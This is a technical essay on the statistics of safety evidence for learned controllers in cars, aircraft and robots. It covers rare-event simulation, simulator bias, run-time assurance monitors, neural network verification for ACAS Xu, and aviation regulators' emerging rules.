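Plain Monte Carlo simulation draws situations at random, about as often as they occur in real operation, and counts the failures. Estimating the failure rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures, as in RAND's calculation for road deaths. If one run in a million fails, that means 96 million runs. A warehouse robot that strikes someone in one mission out of 100,000 would need 9.6 million simulated missions of six minutes each. A thousand computers running in real time would take 40 days to simulate them, and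 would have to repeat the work for the next version of the controller.

### Importance sampling and splitting

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more frequent in the simulator and then corrects for this in the calculation. If $p(x)$ is the natural probability of situation $x$ and $q(x)$ its probability in the simulator, the estimate of the failure probability $\mu$ is

$$\hat\mu = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1(x_i \text{ fails})\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}, \qquad x_i \sim q.$$

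Suppose a worker steps out from behind a rack in one mission out of 10,000, and the robot hits one in ten of these workers, for a rate of one strike per 100,000 missions. The engineers change the simulator so that a worker steps out in half of all missions, which is 5,000 times as often as in reality. To correct for this, they count each simulated strike as 1/5,000 of a real one. In 2,000 simulated missions they would see about 100 strikes, equivalent to 0.02 real strikes, and $0.02/2{,}000$ gives the correct rate. About 1,800 missions are enough for a precision of 20%, compared with 9.6 million if workers stepped out as rarely as in reality.

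This works only if the engineers know where the danger is. Suppose the robot also runs into someone kneeling in the aisle in one mission out of 20,000, always when nobody steps out. The true strike rate is now six in 100,000. About 1,000 of the 2,000 simulated missions have nobody stepping out, and there is a 95% chance that none of them includes such a collision. The estimate then stays near one in 100,000, a sixth of the true rate. In the other 5% of cases, a single collision with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about one in 1,000, far too high. The method is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is exactly right, but a laboratory that runs it once will usually get the low figure.

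Engineers usually judge precision from the spread of their results, but this does not reveal the error because the spread looks small until the second danger appears. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) proved in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that this can happen even in a problem with one variable and two dangerous regions. If the simulator concentrates on one region, the estimate settles on the probability of that region alone, and its error appears small.

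Their remedy is to train a neural network to draw a boundary around all the dangerous situations, deliberately including some safe ones, and then to sample near the most probable point of each part of that region. This gives an upper limit on the failure rate instead of an estimate. To ensure that the boundary leaves out no dangerous situations, they assume that a more extreme version of a dangerous situation is also dangerous. This is plausible for a shorter gap or a higher speed, but the failures of learned controllers do not always follow this pattern.

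Splitting is another way to reach rare failures. Suppose the robot comes within two metres of someone in one mission out of ten, within one metre in a tenth of those, and so on through five stages to contact. The simulator saves its state whenever a run reaches a new stage, then starts several new runs from there with fresh random events. The probability of contact is the product of the five stage probabilities, or one in 100,000. In the ideal case, about 22,000 partial runs estimate it with a precision of 20%. Splitting helps only if danger builds up gradually. If a worker appears from behind a rack 30 centimetres from the robot, the run skips most of the stages.

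### Learned adversarial traffic

Importance sampling becomes much harder in traffic, where dozens of drivers make a decision every tenth of a second. The weight of a test drive is the product of the weights of all the altered decisions, so it can vary enormously from one drive to the next, which makes the estimate vary too. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues limited this variation by altering few decisions. All the simulated vehicles drive naturally except one, which becomes aggressive only at selected moments.

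A neural network learns how probable the aggressive manoeuvre should be at each moment. Its reward rises as the weighted crash estimate varies less, so it learns to make the test efficient rather than to cause as many crashes as possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this because nearly all the data shows uneventful driving. Feng and colleagues therefore calculated a criticality score, a cautious estimate of the chance of a crash within about a second. They call their method dense because it deletes every moment at which the score is zero and joins up the rest. In a simpler task, where the network only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The dense version learned the task, while the ordinary one made no progress.

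They then counted the tests needed to estimate a car's crash rate to within 30%:

| Test | Natural traffic | Learned traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
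| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

For the last two rows, a Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove on otherwise empty tracks in Michigan. A computer tracked the car's position and surrounded it with virtual vehicles. The car reacted to these vehicles, and collisions with them caused no damage.

The simulated results are more convincing than the track results because Feng and colleagues could check them against tests in natural traffic. They ran 234 million of these tests on the simulated 400-metre highway. The crash rate was 1.6 in ten million in natural traffic and 3.2 in 1,000 in the learned traffic, but after weighting, the two sets of tests agreed on the overall crash rate, the types of crash and the speeds at impact. Nobody can make the same comparison on a real track, because it would take 25 million laps. The track tests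 ended once the estimate looked precise enough, but an estimate can look precise even when a danger is missing from the sample.

Feng and colleagues had the same problem in training. When the network learned from tests it had generated, it underestimated the crash rate. They avoided this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule for the aggressive manoeuvres. Their tests varied only the other vehicles and the shape of the road, so the crash rates don't account for rain, glare or roadworks.

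### The University of Michigan's behavioural safety assessment

Much of the same group has since turned the method into a two-stage assessment that outsiders could apply to any car without access to its software. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the assessment, and *Part II* (2026) reports the results.

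The first stage, the Behavioral Competency Test, resembles a driving test and covers 14 skills, such as responding to a vehicle that cuts in. For that skill, the assessors took 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic and graded the possible cases by how hard the car must brake. The high-risk cases require braking that fewer than 1% of human drivers used. The assessors then chose 36 cases across the risk levels and ran each three times. The car fails the skill if it collides in any run.

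The assessors stop adding cases when a formula reaches 95% confidence. The formula assumes that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones, and the range of cases treated as similar is narrower when the risk is high. In the cut-in example, Liu and colleagues set the probability of a hidden failure within that range to zero. The 95% therefore describes how well the cases cover the possible cut-ins, and it depends on an untested assumption. Even if the 36 cases had been independent random draws from real traffic, passing them all would support only the claim that the failure rate is at most 8%.

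The second stage, the Driving Intelligence Test, estimates a crash rate over whole laps through simulated traffic. Human crashes mostly come from errors of attention and judgement, so each simulated driver sometimes overlooks one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The assessors adjusted the frequency of these errors until the simulated traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records. They then used importance sampling to make dangerous manoeuvres more common, choosing those that would probably cause a crash if a human were driving the test car.

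Liu and colleagues tested Autoware in both stages in simulation. It passed six of the 14 skills, including following another car and obeying traffic lights. It hit the pedestrian in 79% of the cases where one crossed outside a crosswalk, and collided in 71% of the cases where an oncoming vehicle was in its lane. Over about 3,500 laps, its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

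The laps also revealed a fault that testing a list of cases would probably have missed. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes planned a new path and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, so the car could pass one case and fail a nearly identical one. The developers fixed the fault after the assessors reported it, but the fault is still a reason to doubt the first stage's assumption about similar cases.

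Tests on a real track were much smaller. A Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 faced a dummy car turning left across its path and a dummy child crossing the road, in five cases each, and passed all ten. By the failure-free formula, ten passes support a failure rate of no more than 26%, so the test mainly shows that outsiders can assess a commercial car this way. The Lincoln with Autoware drove laps among virtual traffic and had several kinds of virtual crash, as in the simulation.

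In both the simulated and real Autoware laps, the assessors gave the software the exact positions of all other road users, so it didn't have to detect them with its sensors. The crash rate therefore excludes crashes caused by failing to detect another road user, such as a pedestrian. Autoware's crash rate was also easy to measure because it crashed once per 330 miles. About 32,000 miles of plain simulation would have measured that rate to within 20%, whereas a car as safe as a human driver would require 32 million miles. Such a car needs the accelerated test more, but it probably also fails in ways that a model of a human driver predicts less well.

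### Scenario catalogues and their missing statistics

The 14 skills are a small example of scenario-based testing, which most of the car industry prefers to counting miles. Engineers first describe a situation in words, such as "a car cuts in from the left". They then convert the description to a machine-readable format and give each quantity a range, such as a gap of 5 to 50 metres. Choosing one value from each range gives a concrete test. *SceML* (2021) describes this as a more direct way to find critical traffic situations than waiting for them on the road.

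*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) argues that scenario-based tests have no good rule for when to stop and give no estimate of the remaining risk. A developer can report that a car passed every scenario in a catalogue, but that only describes which situations the tests included. To turn the results into a failure rate, the developer would have to weight each scenario's result by its share of driving, as with recorded data.

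Finding many faults doesn't show that a system is safe either. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing a hundred of those faults improves safety less than repairing one that causes a failure every five years.

They also compare catalogue testing with random testing for a car with a single fault. Suppose a catalogue has 20 scenarios, the fault occurs in only one of them, and the developer can run 10,000 tests. Catalogue testing allots 500 tests to each scenario, while random testing allots them in proportion to how often each scenario occurs naturally.

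| The faulty scenario | Chance that the catalogue finds the fault | Chance that random tests find it |
|---|---|---|
| Makes up 0.1% of driving, and the car fails in 1% of cases | 99% | 10% |
| Makes up 50% of driving, and the car fails in 0.02% of cases | 10% | 63% |

The catalogue does better when the faulty scenario makes up less than 5% of driving, the share it would have if all scenarios were equally common. Nobody knows in advance where the faults are, so a developer has good reason to use both methods.

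Random tests are clearly better for estimating the remaining risk, though. If the car passes all 10,000, its failure rate is at most 0.03% at 95% confidence. If it instead passes 500 tests in each scenario, it might still fail in up to 0.6% of cases in the most common scenario. If that scenario makes up half of all driving, the overall limit is 0.3%, ten times higher. Even this limit assumes that the engineers sampled the tests within each scenario in the proportions found in real driving and that the catalogue of scenarios is complete.

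### When the simulator is wrong

Suppose that in 99.99% of missions, a simulator correctly predicts whether the warehouse robot will hit someone. In the remaining 0.01%, the simulated robot stops in time, but the real one slides on a wet patch and hits a worker. The real robot therefore hits someone in at least one in 10,000 missions, which is at least ten times the rate of one in 100,000 that the engineers want to demonstrate. A billion simulated missions could show that the simulated robot meets this target even though the real one does not.

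Zhao and colleagues divide the difference between a simulated and a real estimate into three parts:

$$\hat\theta_s-\hat\theta_r = (\hat\theta_s-\theta_s)+(\theta_s-\theta_r)+(\theta_r-\hat\theta_r).$$

Here $\theta_s$ and $\theta_r$ are the true failure rates in the simulator and on the road, and the hats mark estimates. More simulated runs reduce the first part, and more road tests reduce the last. The middle part is the simulator's bias, which only a better simulator can reduce.

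One proposal is to accept a simulator if its estimate is probably within a chosen tolerance of the real-world one. In a hypothetical example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The calculated probability that the two rates are within the tolerance of two percentage points is 83%, below the required 95%. Running 4,000 simulated scenarios raises it to 91%. After engineers improve the simulator, it gives a rate of 2.9% and passes. They then run 50,000 scenarios and get a near-miss rate between 2.69% and 2.98%.

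That narrow range applies to the simulator. The 500 road scenarios alone are compatible with any failure rate from about 1.8% to 5%. The tolerance is also 2,000 times as large as a failure rate of one in 100,000. If failures were that rare, 500 road scenarios would almost certainly include none, and a simulator in which the car never fails would seem to match them perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and would add evidence that the simulator's physical models are appropriate and that its developers worked carefully, but they leave how to combine that evidence with the test results to future work.

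Robotics researchers often report the correlation between simulated and real scores across several policies. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, using a video model that predicts the results of the robot's actions. *DreamFAR* (2026) reports 0.71 over six combinations of policy and task, with simulated scores that tended to be too high. A high correlation is useful for ranking policies, but it does not show that the simulated scores are accurate. If a simulator halved every policy's failure rate, the correlation would still be 1.

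### Correcting a simulation with a few real trials

Engineers can measure a simulator's bias by running the same situations in both worlds. Suppose a robot arm picks up 36 of 60 real objects, or 60%, and 42 of their simulated copies, or 70%. The simulator is ten percentage points too optimistic. If the arm then succeeds with 68% of 700 other simulated objects, the corrected estimate is 58%. This is prediction-powered inference in its simplest form:

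$$\hat\mu = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (Y_i-G_i)+\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N G'_j.$$

Here $Y_i$ and $G_i$ are the real and simulated results for pair $i$, and $G'_j$ is the result of additional simulation $j$. The first term removes the bias, however large, as long as the pairs are a random sample of the conditions of use.

The older method of control variates multiplies the simulated results by a factor $\beta$ chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. With the best $\beta$, its variance is

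$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1-\frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results across the pairs. With unlimited simulation, the number of real trials needed falls to a share $1-\rho^2$ of the original. That is 19% for a correlation of 0.9, 51% for 0.7 and 75% for 0.5.

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at the chip maker NVIDIA that combined real drives with simulations reconstructed from recorded drives. The test estimated how close a car comes, on average, to other vehicles at intersections. The correlation between real and simulated results was above 0.9, and 138 real drives paired with simulations, plus 781 additional simulations, gave the same precision as 807 real drives.

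For a four-legged robot that had to walk at a commanded speed, the correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07, so simulation did not reduce the number of real tests needed. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of their 200 pairs to train a network that predicts the real result from the command and the simulated result. This raised the correlation to 0.62, and they calculate that 145 pairs would then match 200 real tests. Adding the 50 training pairs brings the total to 195, so the method saves only five real tests unless the training data comes from elsewhere.

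*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) points out that confidence intervals from control variates can be too narrow when there are few pairs of real and simulated trials, because the variance is itself estimated. In tests, adding simulations sometimes made the intervals less reliable. The paper's method, SureSim, uses prediction-powered inference with intervals that are valid for any number of trials.

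One test of combining real and simulated trials used a robot arm that had learned to put a tomato on a plate and now had to handle other objects. Each evaluation used 60 real objects, each tried from five starting positions and paired with a simulated copy, plus up to 700 more simulated objects. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. Adding simulation narrowed the 90% confidence interval for the average score from 18.7 to 16 percentage points, and matching that with the real robot alone would take over 25% more trials. For π0, a general-purpose robot policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the extra trials needed were a little over 20%. Without the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation no longer reduced the number of real trials needed.

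*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) has since applied the same approach to delicate manipulation tasks. Saving a fifth to a quarter of the attempts is useful when a person has to reset the table after each one. But these experiments measure average scores, and Luo and colleagues leave rare, extreme outcomes to future work.

For rare failures, the number of paired missions limits how much the simulator can help. Suppose the warehouse robot completes 1,000 real missions, the engineers repeat each one in the simulator, and nobody is hit in either. By the failure-free formula, this shows only that real strikes that the simulator fails to reproduce occur in at most 0.3% of missions, which is 300 times the limit of one in 100,000. Reducing that figure to the limit would take 300,000 pairs without a disagreement, which is as many real missions as the failure-free test needs without a simulator.

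## Reducing what the data must prove: monitors and formal verification in aircraft

Showing that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure, which no test fleet can supply. Aircraft engineers therefore try to reduce what test data must show about the learned component. They can add a simpler component that takes over when the learned one errs, so that a much higher error rate in the learned one is tolerable. If the learned component is a small neural network, they can also prove that it has some properties for every possible input.

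### The Simplex arrangement

The best-known way to add such a component is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. Its complex controller, here the learned one, performs well, but nobody can fully verify it. Its safety controller performs less well but is simple enough to verify. A decision module switches control of the machine between them. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that developers certify the decision module and the safety controller in advance, and the complex controller can remain uncertified.

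The safety controller can rescue the machine only from certain states. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) calls a state recoverable if the machine will always stay within its limits after the safety controller takes over. The decision module has to switch to the safety controller while the machine is still in a recoverable state, well before it reaches a limit.

F-16 fighters have a system of this kind, Auto GCAS, that prevents them from flying into the ground. Its safety controller is a fixed manoeuvre, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021): the aircraft rolls and pulls up. Suppose a learned controller is flying a similar aircraft, which is descending at 50 metres per second. Rolling level takes one second, and the pull-up then changes the vertical speed by 40 metres per second every second. Ten times a second, the system goes through these steps:

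1. Both controllers receive the sensor data, and each calculates a command.
2. The decision module calculates where the learned controller's command would take the aircraft in the next tenth of a second. Here it would be about 5 metres lower.
3. The module then calculates the lowest point of a recovery from there. The aircraft would lose 50 metres during the roll and $50^2/(2\times40) = 31$ metres during the pull-up.
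4. If that point clears the ground by a set margin, say 30 metres, the module passes on the learned controller's command. Otherwise it passes on the safety controller's command.

The switch therefore happens about 116 metres above the ground. Once the aircraft has climbed away, the learned controller can take over again. The calculation depends on the altimeter, the terrain map and the strength of the pull-up, but not on how the learned controller chose its command, so the developers can retrain the network without repeating the analysis.

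A safety filter changes the command gradually instead of switching. It might reduce a commanded descent from 50 to 40 metres per second, using a barrier certificate to calculate how much change is necessary. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes another variant, which replaces advance verification of the safety controller with checks during operation. In one case study, neural networks control groups of F-16s and sometimes give unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevents collisions. The proof holds only to the extent that the model of the aircraft is accurate.

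Engineers call such methods run-time assurance. ASTM International's standard practice F3269, revised in 2021, describes how to use it in aircraft. Besides the monitor and the switch, F3269 includes an input manager, which checks the sensor data before the monitor uses it. It also allows several recovery functions, so a drone might first try to circle, then to return, and finally to land immediately.

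A monitor can check for more than a dangerous flight path. Bloomfield and colleagues divide theirs into three guards, which cover the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. In the example, the first guard could check that wind and visibility are within the operating conditions, the second that the sensors are working, and the third that the aircraft can still recover.

### The arithmetic of a monitor

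Suppose the learned controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor misses one error in 10,000. The aircraft then fails once in 10 million hours:

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}.$$

This is the usual limit for failures that aviation classes as "hazardous", one step below catastrophic. The failure-free formula gives these tests at 95% confidence:

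| Claim | Test without a failure |
|---|---|
| The learned controller errs at most once in 1,000 hours | 3,000 flight hours |
| The monitor misses at most one error in 10,000 | 30,000 genuine errors |
| The whole system fails at most once in 10 million hours | 30 million flight hours |

One aircraft flying 20 hours a week would complete the first test in about three years and the last in 29,000 years. The saving is slightly smaller than it looks, because each of the two separate tests has a 5% chance of passing a component that is just over its limit, so together they support the combined claim with only 90% confidence. Raising this to 95% requires 97.5% confidence in each test, which takes about 3,700 hours and 37,000 errors.

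Multiplying the two rates is correct even if the components' errors are related, provided that the miss rate is the fraction of this learned controller's errors in service that the monitor misses. But at one error per 1,000 flight hours, collecting 30,000 of those errors would take 30 million flight hours, as long as testing the whole system.

A smaller test leads to the same result. Suppose the aircraft flies 30,000 hours, the learned controller makes 30 errors, and the monitor catches all of them. Thirty errors support only the claim that the monitor misses at most 10% of errors. Multiplying that by the controller's rate of one error per 1,000 hours gives a limit of one failure in 10,000 hours. The 30,000 hours without a failure give the same limit without analyzing the controller and monitor separately.

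Engineers therefore have to produce errors artificially. They can insert wrong commands, search for failures in a simulator, or test the monitor with earlier, worse versions of the controller. These errors may be easier to catch than real ones. A monitor will nearly always detect a sudden command to dive, but it may miss a slow descent caused by a wrong altimeter reading.

Such an altimeter fault is a shared cause of failure, because it misleads the controller and the monitor at the same time. If a share $c$ of the controller's errors has a cause that also disables the monitor, the failure rate per hour becomes

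$$10^{-3}\,[\,c+(1-c)\times10^{-4}\,].$$

With $c = 1\%$, the system fails once in about 99,000 hours, 100 times as often as in the simple calculation. A test with inserted errors would not reveal this, because the altimeter works normally during the test. Butler and Finelli described the same problem for redundant programs. Separate sensors and computers reduce the risk, but an unusual condition such as heavy icing could still affect both.

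The two components may also share software. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. An operating system crash that also stops the decision module or the safety controller removes that protection.

Monitors are still valuable because much of the evidence for a simple monitor does not have to come from counting errors. Engineers can trace each requirement of a short decision module to its code and check the recovery calculation with algebra. They then need data to establish a few physical quantities, such as the altimeter's error and the time the aircraft takes to roll level. Test pilots can measure these at a safe altitude as often as they like, without waiting for the learned controller to make a mistake.

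But the safety controller needs its own evidence. If it fails in one recovery out of 1,000, the system fails once in a million hours even with a perfect monitor. False alarms can also cause accidents. Suppose the monitor takes over unnecessarily once every ten hours, and the recovery manoeuvre causes an accident once in a million uses. That adds one accident in 10 million hours, which doubles the failure rate in the example.

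The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, lists three open questions about run-time assurance: whether the designers built the monitor's model correctly, why they use the secondary system only as a backup if it can guarantee safety, and how much confidence in that guarantee is enough. The second question is the easiest to answer, because a backup that only rolls the aircraft and pulls up to avoid the ground cannot fly it to its destination.

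### What researchers proved about ACAS Xu

The best-known proofs about neural networks for aircraft concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It belongs to the ACAS X family, and the FAA says developers used machine learning to build that family's risk models. An early version of ACAS Xu looked up its advice in a table of over two gigabytes, too large for many aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes.

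Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles that describe its position and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network outputs a score for each of five pieces of advice, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system selects one of 45 networks based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network has 300 neurons, in six layers of 50, and about 13,000 weights.

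In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues published *Reluplex*, a method for proving properties of such networks, and tried it on ten properties of ACAS Xu. One property is that a network must not rate "clear of conflict" as the best advice if the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and flying towards the drone at high speed. They proved this for 42 of the networks. For some other properties, the method either found an input that violated the property or ran out of time.

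The proof covers every combination of inputs in the stated range. Testing 100 values of each input would take 10 billion tests and still miss the values in between. Reluplex can cover those too because the neurons are simple. Each one calculates a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Once we fix which sums are positive, the whole network is a linear function, and a computer can easily check whether any input violates the property.

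With 300 neurons there are $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, possible patterns of positive and negative sums, too many to check one by one. Reluplex therefore fixes a neuron's sign only when it cannot make progress otherwise, and it discards large groups of patterns at once when they contradict the property's conditions. If no pattern allows a violation, the property holds.

### What a proof leaves out and what tools can handle

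A proof of this kind does not cover the sensors that supply the network's inputs. If a faulty sensor reports an oncoming aircraft as far to one side, the network receives an input outside the range the property covers, and "clear of conflict" may get the best score. The two aircraft may then collide even though the proof is correct.

The property may also be too weak. A network that always recommended a strong left turn would never output "clear of conflict", so it would satisfy the property even when a left turn led into the other aircraft's path. Proving that the two aircraft will not collide requires a model of how both move and respond over many decisions. Engineers also have to write down every property that matters, and ten properties cover only a small part of what people expect from a collision-avoidance system.

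The network on the aircraft may differ slightly from the one in the proof, for example because the onboard computer rounds numbers differently. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer warn in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that differences between training and onboard computers can cause subtle discrepancies.

Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Tools have still improved greatly, and newer ones such as α,β-CROWN can settle most of the ACAS Xu properties in seconds or minutes. They calculate upper and lower bounds for each neuron and split the problem only where the bounds are too loose. An annual competition for these tools has included an image network with 138 million weights.

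For image networks, though, the properties that can be proved are usually much more modest. Engineers might prove that a landing system still finds the runway in one photograph if every pixel's brightness changes by up to 0.4%. Nobody can write a formula over pixels that describes every image of a runway, so engineers cannot formally state the property "the network finds every runway", let alone prove it. Formal verification therefore suits networks with a few well-defined inputs, such as distances and speeds. A camera-based system still needs test data to show how often it fails.

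### EASA's learning assurance

Regulators also reduce the burden of proof by keeping learned components out of the most critical functions for now. EASA excludes them from assurance levels A and B, so the highest level available is C, for functions whose failure would be "major". The usual limit for such failures is one in 100,000 flight hours, which would still take 300,000 failure-free hours to demonstrate. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that EASA does not allow a learned component a lower level merely because it is part of a larger system. A monitor therefore does not automatically make the learned component easier to assess.

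EASA's concept paper sets numbered learning assurance objectives for the data and the model. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, quotes EASA as expecting traceability and independence between the data sets.

Under the objectives for the model, developers who convert it to run on an aircraft computer must show that the conversion has not made it worse. The objective most relevant to how much data is needed is LM-04, which calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds, meaning numerical limits on how much worse the model may perform on new data. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect developers to meet it by combining testing and theory to show that the model "will not fail under new inputs".

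No statistical bound can show that much. Since VC bounds are usually vacuous for large networks, a useful bound generally has to come from an independent test set. The objective therefore determines how much data is needed only once someone has chosen the error rate.

EASA also funded a two-year research project on these questions. Its *MLEAP final deliverable* gives developers a grid for choosing methods to assess whether their data is complete and representative, but the answer still depends on the application.

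The rules are unfinished. EASA proposed detailed specifications, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They would limit how critical a learned component may be and forbid it from learning in service, though developers could still retrain it on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled process. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add this general framework to the regulations for each area of aviation. The new issue of EASA's concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, was open for comment until 12 August 2026 and is the last planned under the current roadmap. In September, EASA still described both the concept paper and NPA 2025-07 as proposals.

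### The FAA's roadmap and the joint standard

The FAA is learning from individual projects before it writes general rules. Its roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. The FAA will deal with fixed systems first because nobody can assess each version of a system that keeps changing. It also wants to begin where failures do the least harm. For small uncrewed aircraft, it thinks level D, the lowest level at which a failure has any effect on safety, may be appropriate even for systems that could cause a loss of control.

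In one early project, Collins Aerospace developed a neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It is a level D function and replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data and process, and test results. The two then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing requirements. That agreement is an important precedent, but a pilot still decides whether to follow the network's advice.

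Projects like this also avoid much of the data problem, because the network imitates an existing algorithm that engineers can use to generate as many correct answers as they want. The same is true of the ACAS Xu networks, which imitate a table. The FAA plans to study this use of AI alongside two harder ones, recognising features in images and perceiving the surroundings. No algorithm can supply the correct answers for those two, so people have to collect and label real data.

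According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of a trained model, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and whether the data covers all valid input values. The applicant then has to show that the deployed system meets these requirements. The 2024 roadmap estimated that harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US research project that ran until 2024, concluded that assurance methods and certification processes still need significant advances.

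The two regulators are also helping to write a common standard, called ARP6983 by SAE International and ED-324 by the European body EUROCAE. The first issue of *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) is limited to supervised learning, to models that do not change in service, and to level C and below, so it excludes controllers trained by reinforcement learning. A first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and planned publication has slipped from June to 31 December 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a report on reinforcement learning to follow by mid-2027.

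Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is worried the draft focuses on how developers build a model rather than on how well the deployed model works. This concern is reasonable, because a careful process can still produce a network that fails too often. But testing the finished product cannot by itself establish very low failure rates, so regulators will need evidence from both the development process and testing.

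Neither EASA's objectives, the FAA's roadmap nor the committee's outline of the joint standard specifies a number of flight hours, images or encounters. The outline leaves performance and data quality to requirements that developers set for the whole system. An applicant still has to use the failure rate in those requirements to calculate how much data is needed, and persuade the regulator that the calculation is sound.

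### Test flights with learned controllers

The US Air Force and the research agency DARPA have given learned controllers a much more direct role on the X-62A, a modified F-16. The programme began flying them in December 2022 and had made 21 test flights by September 2023. Over that period, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That September, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, starting with defensive manoeuvres and moving on to attacks in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

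Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch off the learned controller at any time, although they did not need to during the dogfights. They did the job of the decision module and safety controller in the Simplex architecture, so the Air Force could fly the learned controller long before anyone could measure its reliability. Even if all 21 flights had used the same software without a failure, they would support only the claim that the failure rate is at most 13% per flight. The software changed often, which weakens even that claim.

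Developers can collect data faster for detection aids, because one flight can include many encounters. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* reports that Iris Automation flew more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train a camera-based system that helps people detect and avoid other aircraft. If these had been independent test encounters and the system had missed no aircraft, they would support a miss rate of at most one in 5,700. Because the company used them for training, it would need new encounters to support such a claim.

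## Testing robot policies with tens or hundreds of trials

Robot laboratories rarely run more than a few dozen trials, because a person has to put the objects back after most of a robot arm's attempts. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 recent papers on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The papers typically reported 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none gave a confidence interval. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) reviewed 113 papers on robots with multi-fingered hands and found that only 70 state how many trials a success rate is based on.

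A few dozen trials can show that one policy is much better than another. They cannot show that a failure is rare.

### Exact limits on a success rate

Suppose a robot arm succeeds in $k$ of $n$ independent trials. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the lowest success rate $p_L$ at which a result this good would still have a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,p_L^{\,i}\,(1-p_L)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

With 95% confidence, the true success rate is at least $p_L$. If every trial succeeds, only one term remains and $p_L = 0.05^{1/n}$, the same as the failure-free formula. The bound is called exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself rather than the usual normal approximation, which fails near 0% and 100%. For example, after 20 successes in 20 trials, the approximation gives an error margin of zero.

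| Result | Success rate shown with 95% confidence | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 19 of 20 | 78% | 22% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% | 14% |
| 45 of 50 | 80% | 20% |
| 50 of 50 | 94% | 6% |
| 300 of 300 | 99% | 1% |

A robot that succeeds in all 50 trials could therefore still fail as often as once in every 17 attempts. The estimate is even less precise when a robot succeeds about half the time. For an arm that succeeds in five of ten trials, the two-sided 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 19% to 81%.

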